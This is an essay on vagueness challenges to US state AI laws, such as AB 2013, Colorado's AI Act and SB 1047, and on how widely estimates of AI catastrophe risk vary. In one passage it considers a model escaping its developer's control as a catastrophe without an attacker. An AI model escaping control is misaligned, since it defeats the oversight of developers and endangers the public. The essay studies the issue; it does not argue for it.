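California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI systems to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, how many data points it contains, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, then asked Judge Jesus Bernal for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while the lawsuit continues. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win.

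xAI's vagueness claim concerned the scope of the duty. The company argued that the law did not explain which systems and datasets it covered or how much detail was enough, and that cautious developers would publish more than they had to. The teacher in Washington State would say too little, while the developer would say too much and lose some of its trade secrets. The Constitution also protects people from having to speak, but it is less obvious that the stricter test, which judges developed because fear makes people keep quiet, should apply with full force here.

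Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. He said "high-level summary" might not be "the picture of clarity" by itself, but a precise list of topics followed it. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal replied that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not claimed the word was ambiguous by the industry's standards.

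The second observation is stronger, because a law can rely on words that have a settled meaning in a trade, as Justice Sutherland acknowledged in the Oklahoma wage case. But using a word easily does not prove that its limits are clear. A developer that trains a model on a million books of 100,000 words each could report a million data points or 100 billion, and the law does not settle which, even though it allows general ranges. An honest company probably runs little risk, though, because it can publish either figure and explain what it counted.

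The list of topics is also open-ended, and xAI objected that it could not know what else to include. Bernal answered that an incomplete list was probably enough, because a law need not list any factors to be clear. Judge Fisher had applied that principle to the No Fly List. The comparison is inexact because Fisher was discussing factors that officials would weigh when judging a traveler, whereas AB 2013's list tells a company what to publish. A company that has covered all twelve topics still cannot be certain that it has published everything required.

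OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. This suggests that developers can understand the law, although no judge has decided whether those summaries are detailed enough.

Bernal held only that xAI had not shown that it would probably win, without deciding whether the law was valid. He left some questions for later, including whether the law's references to "training" and "development" data mean the same thing. xAI appealed, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California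 force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more like a catastrophic-risk law because it required developers to forecast risks. Developers of "high-risk" systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or "reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, education or health care. Each violation could cost up to $20,000.

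xAI sued in April 2026. It called several terms vague, including "algorithmic discrimination", "historical discrimination", "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care", according to Cahill and the National Law Review. These terms concern the harm and the scope of the duty. Neither account mentions an attack on "reasonably foreseeable", the part that concerns likelihood, though the National Law Review's list is not complete.

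xAI's complaint that the law left key terms undefined was partly wrong. The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to discrimination laws that judges and employers have applied for decades. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and Justice Jackson had recommended it in *Boyce* as clearer than "so far as practicable".

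The forecast could also be fairly simple. Suppose a company tests a hiring tool and finds that it recommends 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, and federal hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treated anything below 80 percent as evidence of a discriminatory effect, so the company can see the risk in its own results. The forecast would be harder for the developer of a general chatbot, which would have to guess which employers might use the chatbot to choose applicants, and how.

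The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) described this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the law would require companies to treat people differently by race and sex to avoid unequal results. The National Law Review reported that the department relied only on the right to equal protection, while Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* also mentioned compelled speech and undue burdens. Neither account mentions vagueness.

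Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause in enforcement that both sides had requested, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules*. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, and xAI agreed to ask for that injunction within 28 days after the state adopted final rules. Because both sides agreed to the pause, it is not evidence that the law was vague.

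The legislature then replaced the law before it took effect, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and Polis signed the new version on May 14. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and mainly requires companies to tell people when an AI system was involved in a decision against them. It drops the duty of reasonable care, so judges will probably never decide whether that duty was too vague. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the deadline for xAI's motion now depends on the rules for the replacement, and that xAI can amend its complaint. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

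### What is "materially detrimental" to a child?

NetChoice has had more success. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022) applies to online services that children are likely to use. It forbids a business from using a child's personal information if it knows, or has "reason to know", that the use is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or "well-being". Some other uses of data are legal only if the business can show a compelling reason that they are in "the best interests of children". The act also restricts "dark patterns", designs that undermine a user's choices. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

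On March 12, 2026, eight days after Bernal's order, the Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) that these provisions were probably void for vagueness. The disputed words described the harm. California gave examples of clear violations, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Judge Milan Smith called these extreme cases and thought the difficult ones involved lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The statute gave no guidance on which of these counted as harm.

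Smith was also troubled that the law referred to "a child", because one child's reaction could then be enough to break it. Suppose a video service has two million young users, and autoplay seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them. The service should expect to harm about 20 children and is practically certain to harm at least one, so it can be sure of breaking the law without knowing the exact rate. Now suppose autoplay also makes one user in ten lose some sleep. If lost sleep is not materially detrimental, the maximum fine for negligence is $50,000. If it is, 200,000 children are affected and the maximum is $500 million, so the service's position depends almost entirely on what counts as harm.

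California argued that "best interests" already had a meaning in family courts. Smith replied that a family judge considers one child, with evidence about that child's life, while an online business has to decide in advance what is good for every child who might use its service. Legal terms can therefore lose their settled meaning when a law applies them to a forecast about a large group.

The phrase "reason to know" did not cure the law's vagueness either. Smith compared the Design Code with a drug law that applies to people who possess pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in cold medicine, with reasonable cause to believe it will be used to make illegal drugs. A person might misjudge how likely that is, but he knows what he has to predict. Under the Design Code, a business had to know whether something was "materially detrimental" without knowing what that phrase covered.

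NetChoice's free speech arguments did worse in the same decision. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that anyone who claims a whole law violates the First Amendment must identify everything the law covers and compare its invalid applications with its valid ones. Smith found that NetChoice had not done this. He did not require it for the vagueness claims, because the unclear words were in the text of the law, but he cited the rule that judges must be especially strict about vagueness when speech is involved. A company that pleads both claims can get this stricter vagueness test even if it cannot prove that the law violates free speech.

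The ruling is preliminary, and the case returned to the trial court with those provisions still blocked (Cooley, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, 2026). Other states' laws on children's online services use the same terms (Marmor, *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, 2026), so the decision could lead to more challenges.

### Words about likelihood

The Design Code also requires a business to estimate its young users' ages with "a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" created by its handling of data, or else give every user the protections meant for children. The trial judge thought NetChoice's vagueness challenge to this rule would probably fail. The Ninth Circuit considered only a free speech objection to the rule and sent it back for more evidence. A business that doubts its estimates can protect everyone, much as an importer unsure whether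 to report a fire can report it.

| Law | Disputed words | What they concern | Ruling on vagueness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | "high-level summary", "dataset", "data point" | Scope of the duty | Probably not vague (trial court; appeal pending) |
| Colorado's AI Act | "algorithmic discrimination", "historical discrimination" | Harm | None; law replaced |
| Colorado's AI Act | "high-risk", "reasonable care" | Scope of the duty | None; law replaced |
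| Design Code, data and dark patterns | "materially detrimental", "well-being", "best interests" | Harm | Probably vague (appeals court) |
| Design Code, age estimates | "reasonable level of certainty" | Likelihood | Probably not vague (trial court) |

The age rule is only loosely comparable to a rule that requires estimating the risk of catastrophe, because a business can check its age estimates against users whose ages it knows, and the age rule offers a safe alternative.

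In July 2026, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* named xAI's appeal over AB 2013 as the threat to three catastrophe laws, SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. It did not report any lawsuit against the three laws themselves. Developers may have had little reason to sue, since California lets them choose their own thresholds and the main duties in Illinois do not begin until 2028.

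According to Transformer, a ruling that AB 2013 is vague would probably do little damage to the other laws, but a broad free speech ruling could do much more. The Supreme Court has made it easier for governments to require businesses to publish plain facts, and xAI wants to limit that leniency to advertising that might deceive people or speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned that accepting xAI's arguments would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. Bernal used an intermediate test for AB 2013, while xAI wants a stricter one and California a more lenient one. Lawfare, a legal website, noted that the choice of test can decide such a case.

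An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling on the Design Code may matter more. The Code required businesses to write reports on the risks that their handling of data posed to children. In 2024 the same three judges held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and they called it "vague and onerous" to make businesses give opinions on whether their services risked harming children. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that such a summary is an opinion about a disputed forecast rather than a fact. California could answer that the Design Code's reports required businesses to consider what content children might see, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the developer won, judges could strike down the duty to publish without deciding whether "foreseeable and material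 risk" is clear enough.

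## How far estimates of AI catastrophe agree

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from less than 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the lowest figure to Yann LeCun and the highest to Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. In *Johnson*, Justice Scalia treated lasting disagreement over how to measure risk as evidence of vagueness, so a developer could cite these estimates to argue that a law requiring risk estimates is vague. But LeCun and Yampolskiy may not be estimating the same thing, because some such estimates refer to human extinction and others to a permanent loss of human power. Surveys are better evidence because all respondents see the same wording.

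### The same question, from 0 to 70 percent

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Kauk calculated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the middle 90 percent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

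AI Impacts, the research group that runs this series of surveys, repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. The median doubled while the mean hardly moved, perhaps because people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

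The group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about one in ten. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may be more likely to reply, or busy ones less likely. The group also thinks that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

Selection was more extreme at a Harvard event on AI risk, where the audience answered a slightly altered version of the question before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean was 50.5 percent. Employees who speak publicly are also a selected group. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade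 above 10 percent. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of three AI companies, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of them, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and does not call them representative.

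It is hard to say which way to correct for this. People who work on AI safety may know more about the danger, or they may have chosen the work because they were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many of the AI experts it covered were skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Part of the spread in estimates may therefore come from differences in what experts have read, and might shrink if they all read the same things. However, the most direct attempt to bring well-informed people together did not support this explanation.

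### Forecasters who did not converge

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, held a tournament from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that it recruited superforecasters, who had already predicted short-term events accurately, and experts on various threats to humanity. The participants worked in teams and could win money for accuracy. The organizers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that this did not happen in most categories.

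The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median domain expert estimated a 12 percent chance of one by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2 percent. For 2030, the estimates were 0.35 percent and 0.01 percent, a 35-fold difference. Participants had months to debate one carefully worded outcome, so confusion over the question explains little of the gap.

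The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run between May 19 and June 10, 2026, that asked the panel about a catastrophe of the same size under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one.

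So two experts can agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give different estimates of the total risk. Suppose both accept the panel's medians and treat its two scenarios as the only possible futures. If one expert thinks rapid progress has a 30 percent chance and the other thinks it has an 80 percent chance, their total risk estimates are 4.4 percent and 8.4 percent. They disagree about the pace of progress, which the next few years will largely settle.

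Experts are also unsure of their own answers. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Those forecasts covered AI progress in general, so the split may be different for catastrophes. If it is similar, a developer that relied on a single expert would remove only about half of the uncertainty.

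Language models' estimates agree far more than people's do. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. In their explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written. A company that asked several chatbots to assess its risk would get a consensus that does not exist among the people whose opinions the chatbots learned from.

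### Which catastrophe?

Researchers have asked about very different harms. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from MIT FutureTech, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from 2025 to 2030, from loss of privacy to weapons, assuming that companies and governments would take no new precautions. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. On average, the experts gave catastrophic harm at least a 10 percent chance for 18 of the 24 risks.

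The table compares these questions with two others. According to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a mean probability of 5 percent in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. The institute's panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

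| Who answered, and when | Harm | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction, AI's share | 2100 | Mean about 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 12% (experts), 2% (superforecasters) |
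| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| Panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) |
| MIT study | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms | 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |

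Some of the answers seem to conflict. If MIT's 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent (one minus 0.9 to the power of 18). The panel's experts said that if an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Combined with their 62 percent chance of such an event by 2050, that gives about 16 percent by 2031, even though their threshold is far lower in deaths and about the same in money.

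The risks in the MIT study overlap, so 85 percent is too high. The two groups also counted different things. The MIT experts could include harms like the collapse of privacy, which have no death toll or price. They also estimated harm over five years, while the panel had to consider a single event. In 2025 the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. Five such years would total more than $100 billion without any single event coming close, although AI would be responsible for only part of the losses. California's law is similarly ambiguous, since it is unclear whether a long series of thefts would be a "single incident".

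Even forecasters who answered the same question disagreed about when to blame AI. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every possible disaster that one without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI threats would remain separate from AI. Suppose a group uses a chatbot to organize its work and then releases a virus it could have made anyway. The first forecasters might count the deaths as an AI catastrophe and the second might not, though they agree on every fact. Lower courts disagreed in a similar way over whether to count crimes that conspirators went on to commit, and Scalia gave that kind of disagreement the most weight.

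None of these studies estimated the risk that the laws describe. The panel's question about 50 deaths is the closest, but its damage figure is 100 times California's $1 billion. It is also broader in one way, because it could count a blackout caused by a faulty AI system, which probably would not fit any of California's categories. The forecasters most often expected the events in question to come from cyberattacks and from AI errors in critical infrastructure. The panel was also asked about all the AI in the world, while a developer has to judge its own models. A 62 percent chance by 2050 is about 4 percent a year if it is steady. If ten developers shared that equally, each would be responsible for about 1 in 250 a year, but the forecasts give no basis for dividing it.

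Careful wording can remove some of these problems. The institute had also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the U.S. government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that this did not count, because the models were already public. The question's wording makes that decision hard to dispute, even if people disagree about whether the question was sensible.

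### An estimate built from parts

Researchers can split a disaster into steps and estimate each step, instead of asking experts for one number. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends this for AI but acknowledges that early models must rely heavily on expert judgment because there are few precedents. It notes that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because engineers can also count how often a plant's pumps and valves fail.

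*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking. It models nine scenarios, chosen with the help of four cybersecurity experts. For each one, it first estimates the risk with little or no AI, using threat data and past attacks. Nine experts then estimated how measurable signs of AI's help to attackers would change each step of a scenario. Language models produced further estimates, which another expert checked for implausible values. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew a random value from the range for each step and combined these values to produce a range for the whole scenario. The simulation shows how uncertain the result is, given the experts' ranges, but it cannot narrow those ranges.

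Uncertainty grows quickly when estimates are multiplied. For example, suppose a law applies to any model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty attack. The developer would estimate this risk by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that its safeguards fail, and the amount the model adds to an attacker's chance of success.

| Estimate | Attempts a year | Chance that safeguards fail | Added chance of success | Added attacks a year |
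|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million |
| Middle | 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3 in 10,000 |
| High | 20 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 6 in 100 |

The last column gives the expected number of attacks, which is close to the probability of at least one attack when the number is small. If attacks are independent, an expected 0.06 attacks a year means a 5.8 percent chance of at least one that year.

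The high estimate is 60,000 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 100. The low estimate is a hundredth of the threshold, the middle one is three times it, and the high one is 600 times it. The three inputs would rarely all be at the same extreme, so most results of a simulation would fall between the low and high figures. But the middle estimate is close enough to the threshold that a modest change in one input determines whether the law applies. If three people a year try and the safeguards fail one time in ten, the law applies when the model adds more than about 1 in 3,000 to an attacker's chance of success, and two biologists could easily disagree about whether it does.

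Better evidence would help with some inputs more than others. The developer can hire people to attack its safeguards and count how often they get through. But even if these tests established that the chance of failure is 0.1, the risk estimate would still range from 5 in a million to 2 in 100, with the threshold inside that range. Police and intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attempts, but a company usually does not. Researchers can test whether a model helps students with a laboratory procedure, but they cannot let the students finish the weapon.

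How much this disagreement matters depends on where the legislature sets the threshold. All three estimates would fall below a threshold of 1 in 10, so the developer could ignore the dispute, and all three would exceed a threshold of 1 in 10 million. A numerical threshold therefore helps most when it is far outside the range of honest estimates, which the legislature would have to know before choosing the number.

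The developer also has to decide what to count, and no evidence can settle that. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success without the model and a 1.1 percent chance with it. In the middle row, the model raises the chance of success by 0.001 for each attempt that gets past the safeguards, so the risk is 3 in 10,000. If the law instead covers every successful attack in which somebody used the model, each of those attempts counts for 0.011, and the risk is 33 in 10,000, eleven times as high on the same facts. A phrase like California's "materially contribute" does not make clear which measure applies.

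### "A serious possibility"

Developers can avoid publishing a range as wide as this by describing the risk in words. Suppose the company with the middle estimate writes in its published summary that the risk of a mass-casualty attack is "very low". One reader correctly takes that to mean less than 1 in 100, while another takes it to mean less than 1 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 300, even though the company has not lied to either of them.

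American intelligence analysts discovered this problem in 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had probably believed that they agreed about the danger.

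The same thing can happen with surveys about AI. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 30.4 percent chose "very plausible", 33.3 percent "somewhat plausible" and 7.8 percent "not at all plausible". A researcher who put the risk at 5 percent might reasonably have chosen either of the first two answers, so this poll is hard to compare with those that asked for numbers.

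An institution can define its probability terms numerically. The United Nations' climate panel, for instance, uses "very unlikely" for anything with a chance of 10 percent or less. These definitions make the panel's reports easier to compare, but they would not suit a law about mass death, because even the high estimate in the example, 6 in 100 every year, would count as "very unlikely".

### What a repeated test can settle

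Experts disagree about future capabilities too, but they can find out who was right. METR, a research organization, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. METR can give the tasks to each new model, and other people can check its work. By contrast, if no AI catastrophe has happened by 2100, that will be consistent with estimates of both 2 percent and 12 percent.

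Kauk asked each model the question about extinction five times and found that the average of the five answers was quite reliable, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The score compares how much a model's answers vary between runs with how much the models differ from each other. It is not evidence that the answers are correct, because it would be just as high if every answer were too large by the same amount.

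A test of what a model can do gives more direct evidence of the danger. Suppose one laboratory finds that a model helps 25 percent of biology students complete a hazardous procedure, and a second laboratory gets 18 percent. They can compare their students, instructions and model versions, and run the test again. But to turn either result into a yearly chance of mass death, they would still need to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how much the procedure matters to an attacker, and repeating the test would not measure either.

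## Would a duty based on the risk of AI catastrophe survive?

Of the AI laws and bills that American legislators have written, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 relied most on a developer's own forecast. It barred companies from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a company would have had to estimate the chance of a disaster from its test results before release. The ban never took effect, because Governor Hochul and the legislature removed it while negotiating the final law, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, contained much the same ban. No judge will rule on either one, but the duty of care that senators have been negotiating could raise the same problem. If the vagueness argument fails against a ban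 like this, it will probably fail against milder AI duties too.

### The argument against the ban

A company asking a court to strike down the ban could reason like this:

1. The law does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk becomes unreasonable.
2. Even if it did, no accepted method would tell the company how likely a catastrophe is.
3. Any estimate depends on how unknown people might misuse the model, and the company can only imagine them.
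4. These uncertainties combine as they did in *Johnson*.
5. The penalty is serious. It can reach $30 million for a repeated violation, and obeying the law may mean withholding the company's main product.

So the company lacks fair notice of which models it may release, and the attorney general has no standard for choosing whom to sue.

Critics of the bills have made parts of this argument. The AI Alliance, an industry group that supports open-source AI, called New York's "unreasonable risk" standard subjective and objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that SB 1047 suffered from "vagueness issues as well as overbreadth". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, on the bill's "chillingly vague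 enforcement regime". All three were trying to persuade legislators or the public, and a legislator can reasonably reject a bill for being unclear even if it is not so unclear that a judge would have to strike it down.

### A real model and an unknown attacker

The government's best reply is to the objection about imagined misuse, because the Supreme Court supplied that reply in *Johnson*. A court applying the RAISE ban would consider a particular model that a company released on a known date, not an imagined crime. It would also have the test results, the safeguards and whatever the staff had written about the danger. A jury would have to imagine only the consequences, as with the man who shot at bottles on his fence.

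Those consequences still depend on a person nobody has identified, like the saboteur at the ammonia tank. How much the company has to imagine depends partly on how it releases the model. If the model runs on the company's servers, its staff can see what people ask it to do. Suppose 300 users of last year's model repeatedly asked for help with dangerous pathogens, and investigators thought four were serious. That is a poor sample of would-be attackers, but other people can check it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and use it where the company cannot see.

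The AI Alliance is therefore right that open-source developers have more difficulty estimating the risk. This difficulty does not help their fair-notice argument as much, because a developer that is unsure can keep the weights private. That answer to the fair-notice argument would be weaker if the risk from even a well-guarded model might exceed the threshold, or if the legislature wanted open-source releases to continue.

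Some catastrophes could happen without an attacker. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considers the objection that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for a company to foresee them all, and calls the concern valid. It concludes that risk thresholds may be especially justified where a single event does large-scale harm and no other company building on the model could be held accountable instead. A model that escapes its developer's control fits that description. To estimate that risk, the developer would not have to guess a stranger's intentions, but it would have no record of past escapes on that scale.

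### The history of "unreasonable risk"

Supporters of SB 1047 pointed out that tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that the bill therefore mostly clarified an existing duty. The phrase "unreasonable risk" also already appears in the Consumer Product Safety Act, the law in the dehumidifier case.

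This is a good answer to the missing threshold. "Unreasonable" requires a jury to weigh the risk against the reasons for taking it, which gives more guidance than "serious" did in *Johnson*. Justice Kagan also wrote in *Dimaya* that an undefined threshold would not be a problem by itself.

But it does much less to supply a method for estimating the risk. Dehumidifier companies could count past fires, while AI developers have no similar record of catastrophes. Techdirt's *SB 1047* argues that "reasonable care" would bring costly lawsuits because the standards and best practices for AI keep changing. Curl's *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), about a California law on chatbots and minors, makes a related point: what counts as reasonable often depends on what most companies in an industry do. In a large industry, a newcomer can copy the others. But only about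 five to eight companies are subject to SB 53's main duties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. If three of them would release a model that doubles the share of students able to complete a dangerous procedure, and three would hold it back, there is no common practice to copy.

Tort liability also usually arises only after somebody has been hurt. A jury then knows who attacked whom and what the model contributed, whereas the ban applied even if nothing had happened. SB 1047 moved partway toward tort law when legislators, at Anthropic's request, amended it so that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, as Brookings explains. After an attack, jurors would not have to imagine the attacker. They would still have to decide how likely the attack had looked beforehand, and people who know a disaster happened tend to think it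 was always likely.

### A few expert companies

Courts' leniency toward business regulation should help the government here, because these companies have unusually large resources for studying a law and consulting officials. LawAI noted that startups with computing budgets of $100 million or more can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. Anthropic also requested an amendment and got it, much as trucking companies commented on drafts of the tunnel regulation in *Boyce*. Justice Clark counted their participation in the regulation's favor.

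Expertise helps most with words that experts use in the same way, such as "model weights" and "fine-tuning", which it makes clear enough for a law. It does not make "unreasonable risk of critical harm" clear enough, because informed forecasters who debated one carefully worded question for months still gave very different answers. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy blog, made a similar objection to outside audits in New York, arguing that auditors would find it just as hard as developers to detect critical harm in advance.

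Arbitrary enforcement is also harder to detect with so few companies. A lawyer can look for a pattern if a police force stops 500 people a year, but if an attorney general sues one of six developers, it may be impossible to tell whether he applied a standard or had a grudge. A commenter on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined Governor Newsom demanding that the attorney general shut down Musk's chatbot, Grok, over offensive posts. In the story, the attorney general refuses because the bill covers only things like weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties and $500 million in damage.

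That answer is convincing for offensive posts, but an attorney general who wanted to please the governor could say that Grok might help somebody make a pathogen. If the law set no threshold, he could call a 1 in 10,000 chance unreasonable for Grok and ignore the same chance for a rival model.

### What is at stake for the company

The penalties are mostly civil, which favors the government. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales, while New York's original maximum of $30 million would have been 6 percent. Being barred from releasing a product may cost a company far more than either fine, so Justice Gorsuch's objection that some civil penalties are worse than criminal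 ones applies better to the ban than to SB 53. He wrote only for himself, however.

Companies would probably add a free speech claim to get a stricter vagueness test. How well that would work depends on what the law restricts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms developers use to train models, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher rely partly on a federal appeals court's decision about Snuffle, an encryption program that a researcher wanted to publish. They also think text that people create with a model is protected. If a court agreed about the weights, a ban on publishing them would face the more lenient vagueness test for business regulation. A ban on offering a chatbot to the public would be harder to classify, because it would prevent users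 from producing protected text.

After these replies, the main remaining objection is that one provision combines an undefined threshold with an unsettled method of estimating risk. *Johnson* leaves open whether that combination is too vague when the law applies to actual conduct and the penalty is a fine.

### Forecasts for the four kinds of duty

No court has ruled on a catastrophe law, so nobody can calculate the odds that one would survive. The vagueness doctrine adds uncertainty because, as Johnson (2023) observes in *Vagueness and Federal-State Relations*, the concepts of fair notice and arbitrary enforcement are themselves indeterminate. The figures below are rough judgments about a challenge to a whole provision on vagueness grounds alone. A provision counts as surviving if judges save it by reading it narrowly.

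| Duty | Its weakest point | Rough chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
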